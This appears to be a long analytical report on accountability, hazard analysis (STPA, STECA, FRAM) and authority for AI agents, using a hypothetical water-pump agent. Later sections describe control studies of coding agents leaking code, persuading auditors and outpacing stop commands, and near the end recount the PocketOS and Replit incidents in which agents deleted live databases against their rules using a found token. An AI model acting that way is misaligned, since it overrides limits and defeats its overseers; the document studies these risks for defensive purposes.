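Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that an agent's apparent decisions always come from objectives and permissions that people chose. If an agent deletes a company's live database, for example, someone defined its permissions, someone designed its training and someone authorised its use. They think the word "autonomous" obscures these choices, because engineers use it to mean working without constant direction, while philosophers use it to mean being able to live by principles one has endorsed.

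This is a good answer to anyone who blames only the agent. It does not refute Matthias, who could accept that people are causes of everything the machine does, because the responsibility gap he describes concerns control and knowledge. Medsker and Virmani themselves write that no individual fully controls how an agent's actions emerge.

A better reply is that the manager can answer for the decision to deploy the agent, and for whether the limits, alarms and staffing were good enough to cope with a bad choice. The manager could not foresee this particular combination of settings, but could foresee that an agent making 73,000 changes a year would sometimes choose badly. Porter and colleagues reason the same way about the shipowner, who could probably foresee that neglected cameras would make a collision more likely, though not the exact image that would make the software fail.

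Ryan and colleagues report the philosopher Lauritz Munch's argument that a gap in responsibility can be a good thing, because it spares individuals from unfair blame and because handing decisions to machines can relieve people of a burden. They share his concern about unfair blame but reject his conclusion. If nobody settles beforehand who is responsible for what, they argue, blame may well fall on whoever is closest, and the organisation learns nothing about how to prevent the same thing happening again. They want clear roles within a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes without fear.

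These replies leave a smaller gap, because people are sometimes hurt even when everyone takes proper care. The ALARP test allows for this. There may then be no one to blame, but someone should have accepted the residual risk and be able to explain why. Courts can also order compensation without finding anyone at fault. AI agents widen the gap because people understand them less well than they understand valves, so it will more often be true that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

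### The moral crumple zone

The reverse problem occurs when a person who had little control gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Lawyers use a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who ends up legally liable because they are the easiest person to sue.

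Porter and colleagues give the example of Elaine Herzberg's death, after which the safety driver in the Uber test car pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled the family's civil claim, so no court examined the company's part. Ryan and colleagues' diagram of the crash shows several failures by Uber that made the driver's job harder to do well. The company had deactivated an automatic braking system, analysed the risks poorly and done little to check that its drivers were paying attention.

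The case also shows that an operator in a crumple zone can still be partly at fault, even when others deserve more of the blame. Porter and colleagues say the driver was negligent, but they object to the driver alone bearing criminal liability.

Employers may be right that some operators, such as an engineer who mutes alarms, will stop paying attention if they expect to escape blame. But automation complacency affects conscientious people too, and a threat of punishment cannot give an engineer more time than the hazard allows. Porter and colleagues' test for a fair role is more useful here. Before deployment, the water company should ask whether a typical engineer, at three in the morning and with one other problem to handle, could notice the pressure falling and correct it. If not, the company needs another control.

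In medicine, researchers have proposed that AI tools should only present information, without recommending treatment, until the law on defective products is updated. Doctors would then be less likely to be blamed for following bad advice, but patients would miss out on some recommendations that would have helped them. The proposal also cannot work for agents, because their purpose is to act.

Blaming the operator, like blaming the agent, draws attention away from managers and suppliers. Amazon, for example, blamed "user error" for an outage that involved its AI coding tool.

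### Duties on named managers

Rules in aviation and finance name a senior person as responsible in advance, to try to keep responsibility from falling on the most junior person present.

British and EU rules require an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for all its activities and carry them out as the regulations require. American rules call this person the accountable executive and require them to control the airline's money and staff. Linking accountability to money is useful because the accountable manager can hire a second person for the night shift, when a duty engineer who sees the need could only ask for one. In the water company, the equivalent would be a director who could pay for better sensors or take the agent off the pumps. The director could not know about every pump setting and would not have to, because they would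 answer for whether the arrangements around the agent are adequate.

Britain's Senior Managers regime began in banking in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. A regulator must approve people before they take specified senior jobs. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank must keep a map of how these fit together. Ryan and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

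One case under the regime resembles the problem of an agent bought from a supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, built and run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure TSB managed the supplier properly, and had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready. The manager in the pump example would be in a similar position after accepting the integrator's word that its software was fit for the network.

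The regime does not cover water companies. Regulators have punished few people under it, so its deterrent effect is hard to judge, and it may encourage managers to produce paperwork that proves they took reasonable steps. Even so, it addresses the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that no one seems responsible for it. The regulator knows whom to question without first having to work out which of 50 people caused the failure.

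### Duties on organisations

The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their work. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This oversight duty could help to protect engineers from blame for failures they had little power to prevent, since a company that made an engineer responsible for oversight without authority or support would itself be in breach.

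These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by amending the Act shortly before then. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 26. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in some products that other EU safety laws already cover. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, deployers already have a duty concerning staff knowledge of AI, but the new regulation weakened it. They now have to take measures to support "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it.

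Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water. The Act's introductory text describes such components as systems that protect infrastructure but are not needed for it to function, such as those that monitor water pressure. The pump agent might not fit that description, because it runs the pumps to save energy, even though its mistakes could make people ill. The Act would apply to a water company in Ireland but not to one operating only in Britain.

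Courts and regulators can also apply older law to agents. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death, and it wrongly replied that passengers could claim the bereavement discount after buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

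The ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple because one company ran the website, the false statement was on record, and the loss was easy to calculate. The ruling rejects the argument that software can take the blame, but it offers little guidance on how to divide liability among a developer, an integrator and a water company.

Four British regulators took the same position in a March 2026 paper, warning that none of them would accept "my agent did it" as a defence, according to Digital Watch's summary in *The future of agentic AI*. They expect the model provider to contribute monitoring and emergency controls, the company that builds the system to adapt those controls to its setting, and the deployer to oversee the system in use. They also hold that when an automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, a person who is present but has no real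 ability to intervene does not count as human oversight under data protection law.

On 8 October 2026 the ICO's director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI about tests and deployments, some of which had reportedly involved agents bypassing protections and reaching outside systems (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Neely (2026) stresses in *AI agents* that these are enquiries and that the ICO has not found anyone in breach. A month later, the ICO's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), added that an organisation cannot transfer its responsibility by giving work to an agent. The ICO also wants organisations to have evidence about their suppliers' systems, rather than relying on labels or contractual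 assurances alone.

On the day of Nevinson's statement, the ICO opened a call for evidence to inform its guidance and a statutory code. Rijo (2026) counts 30 requests in it in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*. One is about what developers should tell deployers so that they can settle which of them is the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data, and which is only a "processor" acting on the controller's behalf. The ICO is certain that some organisation is always responsible, but it is still gathering evidence on how companies can work out which one. Its powers also cover only personal data, which most pump settings do not involve.

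### Agents that give and demand accounts

All these rules make people accountable for the agent. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) examines what it would take for an agent itself to participate in accountability, by explaining its conduct to others and demanding explanations from them. The paper offers a research agenda rather than a working system. The task is difficult partly because scholars do not agree on what accountability is. A review it cites found 113 versions of the concept in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations.

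Cranefield and Oren use a common description of accountability in three phases. In the information phase, one party reports what it did. In the debate phase, the other party questions the report and the first defends it. In the judgement phase, the questioner reaches a conclusion and may impose a sanction. Cranefield and Oren expect accountability to benefit software agents in some of the ways it benefits people. An agent that might face a sanction would put more effort into the goals it has to answer for, and could point to circumstances outside its control when it failed. The questioner could give the agent a better plan.

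An agent that cannot suffer consequences is not accountable in the usual sense, however well it explains itself. Its explanations might still be useful, and the pump example gives a way to test whether they are in each phase.

The agent's explanation would help investigators. If it reported that it slowed the pump because the district's pressure looked healthy, they would check the pressure sensor first. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe what produced the choice. The company would need to compare it with a record that separate software keeps and the agent cannot edit.

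Debate about the cause of a mistake may work better with an agent than with a person, because engineers can rerun the agent's decision in a simulator under different conditions. For example, they can test what the agent would have done if the sensor had carried a warning flag, which nobody can do with a human operator after the event. This is possible only if the company has kept the same version of the model and the same input data. Because the model's responses vary, engineers should repeat the test many times to learn how often the agent makes the mistake, which is more useful than the agent's own explanation of it.

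The proposal is weakest on judgement. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that the public may expect after a failure: putting the error right, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and guaranteeing that it will not happen again. The agent could put some errors right by restoring the pump speed, but it has no money to compensate anyone. It also cannot guarantee that the failure will not happen again, because a promise from this version of the model does not bind the next. The company can guard against a repeat by raising the lower limit on the pump. It could also "punish" the agent by withdrawing its permissions, which would protect the public whether or not the agent had any stake in keeping them.

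Deterrence assumes that an agent is rational and would work better to avoid sanctions. Designers could build such an agent, but it is not clear that agents based on language models behave this way. An agent that did would also have a reason to give misleading accounts of what it did, as people in trouble sometimes do.

Agents could demand explanations as well as give them. In the example, the pump agent might have asked the contractor's scheduling agent why a main was closed and when it would reopen, which could have prevented the illness. Agents can exchange such questions far more often than engineers can, but two agents built on similar models may accept each other's mistakes.

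An agent's account probably has most effect on the people who receive it. If the agent had reported on three nights that the hilltop sensor's reading was not changing, and the manager had done nothing, the manager could no longer say that nobody could have known. Accounts from an agent can therefore narrow the responsibility gap by giving people the knowledge that moral responsibility requires, but only if someone has the job of reading them and the time to do it. Two hundred explanations a day would overload the duty engineer, so the company would have to decide which changes need explaining and who must respond.

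## How can hazards be found before an agent is put to work?

The water company has to know which of the agent's 200 daily changes could be dangerous before it can decide which ones need explaining, and preferably before the agent has access to any pumps. Engineers have several established methods of hazard analysis, but most start from what might break, which is too narrow for an agent. In the hilltop case, the stuck pressure sensor was a fault, but the main that the crew had closed and the low pump speed, which was permitted, were not faults.

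### Why tracing failures is not enough

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components of a system, work out how each might fail, and trace what would happen next. A pump, for example, might fail because a bearing seizes or the motor burns out. In fault tree analysis, engineers start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a district loses pressure only when two pumps both fail, and each independently fails on one day in 1,000, engineers can use the tree to calculate that the probability of losing pressure on any given day is one in a million.

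Both methods work well for pumps and valves. But *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that such methods study the parts separately and then combine the results. This is sound only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system and no feedback loops connect the parts. An agent that reads pressures, changes pump speeds and then reads the new pressures is in a feedback loop by design.

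A standard example of what these methods miss is the 1999 loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, in which every component did what its designers intended. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how the landing legs unfolded as planned, causing a vibration that was within design limits. Sensors in the feet detected the vibration and sent a brief signal to the computer, which registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines, as specified. The craft was still 40 metres up and hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

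Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device also disabled cars on the region's ferries, which then could not unload until tow trucks arrived. Slides from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, classify such cases as "unsafe but not unreliable".

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) can find some hazards that are not caused by broken parts. A team takes each part of a process and applies prompts such as "more", "less" and "late" to what it is supposed to do. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against HAZOP for AI agents because the method assumes that every part has a clear design intent. An agent that makes its own plans has no single intended sequence of steps to deviate from.

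Another difficulty is that traditional methods are most effective late in development, when engineers know the details of the design (Fleming, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, 2015). By then the company may have signed a contract for the agent.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands and feedback instead of components. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it from a wider theory that treats accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because it comes from the method's developers, and researchers presented some of the comparisons at the developers' workshops. The water company can use FMEA for its pumps and STPA for the agent without deciding which method is better.

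### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Analysts who use STPA begin with losses, meaning outcomes that the people affected would find unacceptable. The water company might list three: people become ill or injured, customers lose their supply, and mains or pumps suffer damage. The analysts then identify the states of the network that could lead to these losses in the worst conditions:

- The pressure in part of the network is too low to keep dirty water out.
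- The pressure in part of the network is higher than the pipes can bear.
- A reservoir holds less water than its district will need before the next refill.

The handbook has strict rules for describing hazards. A hazard should be a state of the whole system, so "the pressure sensor sticks" does not qualify, although it may cause one. The company must also have some control over the hazard, which rules out "a heatwave raises demand". Analysts should avoid the word "unsafe", because the list of hazards is supposed to define that word. Seven to ten hazards are usually enough.

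The analysts restate a hazard as a constraint, such as that pressure must stay high enough everywhere to keep dirty water out. They then add a constraint for when that one fails, requiring the company to detect the low pressure and protect customers before they drink the water.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who can command what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. At the water company, managers set the permitted range, the duty engineer can override or suspend the agent, and the agent changes pump settings and raises maintenance orders. Sensor readings, alarms and reports travel back up. Every controller, human or software, has a way of choosing commands and a set of beliefs about whatever it controls. STPA specialists call these beliefs its process model. The agent controls the pumps and is itself controlled by the engineer. Barrett,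 Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider this dual role one reason why AI needs a method like STPA.

A line on the diagram means only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that anyone will obey a command or that feedback will arrive. Even so, the diagram can expose a problem straight away. The repair crew can close a main, which changes which pump speeds are safe, but no line runs from the crew to the agent.

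### Four ways a command can be unsafe

Few commands are dangerous in every situation, so analysts look for the situations where each one is dangerous. STPA has four categories for this, which the table applies to the command "change pump setting".

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent leaves a pump at its night speed as the morning peak in demand begins | Pressure too low |
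| Given when it causes a hazard | The agent slows the pump that feeds a district while the district's other main is closed | Pressure too low |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent speeds up a pump before a crew has reopened the valve downstream | Pressure too high |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent holds a pump at its daytime speed long after demand has fallen for the night | Pressure too high |

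Every pump speed in these examples could be within the permitted range. The range limits only the speed, but the danger also depends on the state of the network. A company that relied on the range alone would therefore leave all four situations uncontrolled.

The company can derive a safety constraint from the closed-main example: *the agent must not slow a pump that feeds a district unless a record less than ten minutes old shows every other main into that district open.* An engineer can test whether the system meets this constraint. The constraint also requires feedback that the system lacks, so crews will now have to log a closure before they turn the valve.

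Writing the constraint into the agent's instructions would not be enough, because a language model may not follow them every time. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) recommends that separate software check each command before it takes effect. In its example, an agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the other people involved. The user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to colleagues, with no attacker involved.

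Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to turn such losses into four kinds of rule. The checking software always blocks some commands, requires others to follow a particular event, lets others through, and requires a person to confirm the rest. The pump constraint could use three of these. The software would block the change if a main is closed, send it to the duty engineer to confirm if the record is out of date, and otherwise let it through. The engineer would see a few doubtful cases instead of 200 changes a day.

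So far Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only on a mathematical model of the calendar agent, using a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were in place, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee depends on accurate information, though. If a crew forgets to log a closure, the pump rule will let the dangerous command through. Doshi and colleagues also confine their approach to agents with a narrow task, which probably includes the pump agent, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that might be asked to do anything.

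### Finding the causes

In the last step of STPA, analysts develop loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command or a hazard could occur. They look for causes in each part of the control loop. Suppose the agent slows the hilltop pump while the other main is closed. It might choose badly despite having correct information, perhaps because its instructions put too much weight on saving energy. It might also have wrong information because a sensor is stuck or the notice of the closure is late.

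Analysts also have to consider cases where the right command does not help. The agent might order the pump back to full speed, but a communications fault might block the order, or the pump might be too worn to restore the pressure. Depending on the cause, the company would revise the agent's instructions, check for frozen readings, or confirm that pumps respond to their orders.

Barrett and colleagues have written prompts about AI for each part of the loop, to help analysts think of causes they might otherwise miss. The prompts do not cover systems with several agents, systems that modify themselves, or whether an AI's goals match its developer's intentions. Analysts can use STPA to record that an agent might ignore a limit and to plan for it, but not to find out how likely a particular model is to do so.

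### Agents inside AI companies

AI developers have the same problem with the agents that work on their own software. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) examined a research agent with access to a developer's confidential code that might try to leak it. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. Mylius drew the control structure, listed unsafe control actions, and traced four of them to their causes.

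Some of the causes were human or organisational. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because managers want to finish important research. In another, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. A search for broken components would probably find neither. But Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find them, and the sketch used for comparison was not meant to be exhaustive. The study therefore shows that STPA can find causes worth knowing about, but not that it does better than another careful method.

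The time STPA takes looks manageable for a water company, especially if it begins with one or two of the worst losses. Mylius answers the common objection that STPA takes too long with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this is one favourable case judged in hindsight. Thomas puts proper training at about 40 hours.

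Mylius had concentrated on the theft of intellectual property. A year later, Carlucci and colleagues added the loss of human control over a developer's own code and computer systems. They count control as lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They studied a generic AI developer with an internal coding agent, reconstructed from public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. They assumed that the developer already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring, human review of code, and sandboxes, which are restricted environments that limit the damage an agent can do. They then used STPA and two other methods to look for risks that remained.

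### STECA: who is supposed to do what?

Fleming introduced System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which suits systems whose details are not yet known. Analysts use a description of how an organisation intends to run the system to check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

AI developers do not publish such a description, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, reports on specific models, and legislation. When the researchers could not tell from these sources who did something, they recorded a gap. They also designed a second pass, in which they compared the resulting requirements with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and marked each requirement as supported, violated or unknown.

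The first pass produced a model with 21 control relationships and about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The public documents covered day-to-day enforcement fairly well, and most of the gaps there concerned whether a control was fast enough or had enough capacity. For example, a human may not review an agent's session until about half an hour after it ends. The documents were much vaguer about who sets policy and keeps it up to date.

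Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions with no named executor:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model may reach;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing quarterly summaries of it;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model in which the company has lost confidence;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

The documents describe four other safeguards: access controls, lists of permitted commands, automatic tests of security-critical code, and sandboxes. Here too, they do not name who writes the policy that each one enforces. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they may not notice that a year of small exceptions has weakened the safeguards overall.

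Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents let a senior safety officer expand deployment, by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but name nobody who can reduce it. This finding is too broad, because their own table also gives that officer decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that the documents don't name anyone who can pause or restrict a model already in use when confidence in it falls.

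These are gaps in what companies publish. A developer may well have someone who can pause a model without having said publicly who it is. But outsiders cannot check an undisclosed arrangement, and California law already requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The water company can apply the same check to its internal documents. If they name a manager who may widen the agent's permitted range but nobody who may narrow it, the company has found a real gap before the agent starts work.

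### When the stop command comes too late

For the STPA part of the study, Carlucci and colleagues modelled the developer as only three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. They identified eight hazards and 22 unsafe control actions. One hazard is that the agent acts faster than the people overseeing it can detect and respond to a problem.

One example is a command from the safety team to stop the agent that arrives after the agent has already produced harmful output. The team might have recognised the problem promptly but had to wait for approval, or the warning might have sat in a queue. The stop command works in both cases, so testing it would not reveal the danger.

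Carlucci and colleagues derive constraints for before, during and after such an event. Oversight must be faster than any agent action that affects safety. Otherwise, the developer must slow the agent down or hold back its output until people catch up. If harm has already occurred, the developer must halt the agent, audit what it did and repair the damage. The water company has a similar problem with pressure waves. Holding back sudden pump changes until separate software has checked them would help more than a faster alarm.

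### FRAM: when nothing goes wrong

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to study cases where everyone's work varies within acceptable limits but the variations combine to cause harm. They divide the work into functions and describe each one under up to six headings: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. They link two functions when the output of one appears under any of the other's five remaining headings. For example, the output of "set alarm levels" is a control on "monitor the pumps". The analysts then consider what would happen if several linked functions varied at once.

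Carlucci and colleagues used six functions, including writing code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. FRAM analysts normally assume that technology varies little, so the researchers had to override that assumption for the agent. They identified four patterns, each with a likely counterpart at the water company.

*Correlated control drift* happens when several safeguards loosen together. One policy function at the AI developer shapes the permissions, the review rules and the monitoring alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to find anything, while the amount of code to review keeps growing. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but problems that one safeguard used to catch now pass through all of them. The water company might widen the pump range during a dry summer, silence a nuisance alarm, and let engineers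 check fewer changes. It would need operating indicators to notice the combined effect.

*Model-swap discontinuity* happens suddenly, when a developer upgrades the agent's model but the monitors are still tuned to the old one. If the pump agent's new model made fewer but larger changes, alarms designed to detect many small ones might miss a dangerous setting. This is one reason to require fresh approval after a model change.

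*Codebase saturation* builds up over months. The agent reads existing code before it writes more, and people merge its work into that code, including tests and documentation. Any consistent bias in the agent's work therefore enters the standards that people use to judge that work. The same could happen with pump records. After a year, most of the "normal" settings in the company's history would be the agent's own, and an alarm that compared new settings with that history would not flag the ones the agent habitually chooses. The company could keep a set of records from before the agent started for comparison.

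In *rationale-anchored review*, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code tends to check whether the code matches the explanation rather than whether the code is right. This affects even careful reviewers with plenty of time. A duty engineer who reads "pump 4 slowed because pressure is healthy" may likewise look for signs of healthy pressure. Showing the engineer the raw readings before the agent's reason might reduce this.

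The patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of them occurs. FRAM analysts are supposed to observe how people actually work, whereas public documents describe how companies intend the work to be done. A company may state that a human reviews all code, even though reviewers sometimes only skim it. The researchers did discard two patterns after closer examination, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality. The water company could do better by having an analyst sit in the control room for a few night shifts. Before launch, the analyst can watch engineers run the pumps themselves, then watch again during a trial in which the agent only recommends settings.

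FRAM also does not cover deliberate evasion. It assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it would mislead analysts about an agent that adapted its behaviour to escape a monitor. STPA is better suited to such agents because it identifies dangerous commands whatever the reason for them, and Mylius's analysis explicitly allowed for an untrustworthy agent. Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA first to find what is unspecified, then STPA to find unsafe commands, then FRAM to study how sound controls might decay. However, they ran the three methods in parallel, so nobody has yet tested that order.

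### Deciding what to fix first

An analysis can produce hundreds of scenarios, more than a company can deal with at once. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank theirs, because ranking them by likelihood would require figures on how often each situation arises, which AI developers do not publish. Estimates made without those figures would look more precise than they were.

A company that analyses its own agent has better information. Suppose the pump agent makes 200 changes a day, a quarter of them slow a pump in a district with two mains, and the other main is closed 2% of the time. An agent that ignored closures would make about 200 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 1 unsafe change a day. These figures are invented, but the company could get real ones from its maintenance records before the agent started. Where it has no figures, it can still rank unsafe commands by severity, because STPA links each one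 to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. Managers can begin with the commands that could make people ill.

The ranking will still depend on who did the analysis. Analysts have to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller, and which scenarios belong together. Carlucci and colleagues accept that others could reach different results from the same documents. For example, none of the 22 unsafe control actions they identified is a command that stops too soon or lasts too long, while Mylius found several of these in a similar setting. STPA makes such judgements visible so that others can challenge them. For a serious hazard, the company could have two teams do the analysis separately and compare their diagrams.

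### Letting a language model do the analysis

Much of this work is repetitive, and a language model could do some of it. Mylius argues that a systematic method makes this more practical because it divides the analysis into small tasks that a person can check. Carlucci and colleagues had a model draft about 250 loss scenarios, which proved too detailed to use, and a separate copy of the model grouped them into about 30 general types (the published list has 35). The researchers checked the work, but they warn that using a model can skew which scenarios people consider and does not guarantee full coverage.

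*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes how such tools typically fail. A model may cite a safety standard that does not exist, or write a constraint too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". The tool may also keep no record of which model and instructions produced a result, so nobody can audit it.

To address this, they have ordinary software control the structure of the analysis. The software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. For example, two pump-agent commands would produce eight slots. The model must either fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot omit a category by accident. Other software then checks for vague wording and doubtful citations, and an engineer judges the content.

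Tetteh and colleagues ran this tool with five models on a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o produced the fewest unsafe control actions, an average of 45 per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most, an average of 183. When the researchers repeated the runs for four of the models, the counts were mostly stable. A company that used only one model might therefore get much the same list every time and wrongly assume it was complete. A longer list may contain trivial or repeated items, so it is not necessarily better. Newer models than these may be more thorough.

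On 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, instructions containing 21 rules about hazard analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while general advice to be helpful, harmless and honest barely changed it. Tetteh and colleagues also report that one of their earlier results, about how stronger instructions affected coverage, disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled settings. A company should keep the model version, settings and instructions with any analysis it relies on.

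If the water company uses a language model to look for hazards, it should use a different model from the one that runs its pumps. Even then, the two may miss some of the same hazards. The company should also have its engineers and repair crews draw the control structure. In Tetteh and colleagues' tool, the model proposes the controllers, and the software uses them to create the slots. If the model leaves out the repair crew, there will be no slot for a closed main, however carefully the model fills in the others.

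## How should an agent's authority be set, supervised and withdrawn?

Once the water company knows which of the agent's commands could be dangerous, it has to decide which commands the agent may give without asking anyone. Companies already make this decision about people. A new duty engineer gets a badge and a login, shows proof of training, receives the keys to some rooms but not others, and works beside a colleague for the first few weeks. The company gives the engineer more authority as they build a good record, and may suspend them after a serious mistake.

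Most of these steps have a counterpart for an agent. It can have its own login, pass tests before it starts, and spend a month recommending settings before it applies any. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents in a similar way. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how GovTech first gave the agents only to its own staff, for use on non-critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested new safeguards before extending the agents to other government agencies.

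### Where the comparison with an employee fails

A month of good work is limited evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose the agent makes 6,000 changes in 30 days and none puts the network into a hazardous state. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of hazardous changes is below about one in 2,000. At 73,000 changes a year, that could still mean about 36 hazardous changes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 changes without a hazardous one, which would take 150 days. The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, so a good record in a mild spring is poor evidence of how the agent will perform in a drought.

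An agent's record does not carry over to a new model the way an engineer's experience carries over after a training course, so the company has to restart the 150-day count after an update. If the supplier replaced the model every three months, no version would complete the 150 days.

When several pumping stations run the same version of an agent in similar conditions, a trial at one is useful evidence about the others, whereas engineers have to be assessed individually. But a serious fault at one station is also a reason to suspend the agent at all of them. A company seldom has to suspend all its engineers at once, but it may have to suspend every copy of an agent, so it needs enough staff to run the network without them.

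Calling an agent an employee may do harm. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites research by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor that found managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

Finally, employers can leave some limits unstated for human staff because people understand what a key is for. An engineer who finds a master key in a colleague's drawer knows not to use it, but an agent that finds one may use it.

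### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS provides software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a routine task to a coding agent from the software company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane's account, which Aquino reports, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using a token (a digital key that lets software give commands) that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Nine seconds later the live database was gone, and the backups appeared to be gone too.

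Crane had configured the agent with explicit safety rules. In a similar failure nine months earlier, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent had been told not to proceed without human approval, and that the deletion affected data on more than 1,200 executives. Both agents had permissions that allowed them to take actions their instructions prohibited.

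Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, gives the company's version of events. The token had Railway's widest setting, which gave access to everything in the account. Railway's software accepted the command as it would have accepted one from a customer's own script. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both (Railway, 2026).

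Railway also recovered the data. The OECD's incident-database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists "significant data loss", but Abdelwahab writes that the customer has everything back. The lasting harm was probably the 30-hour outage, during which rental companies could not see their reservations.

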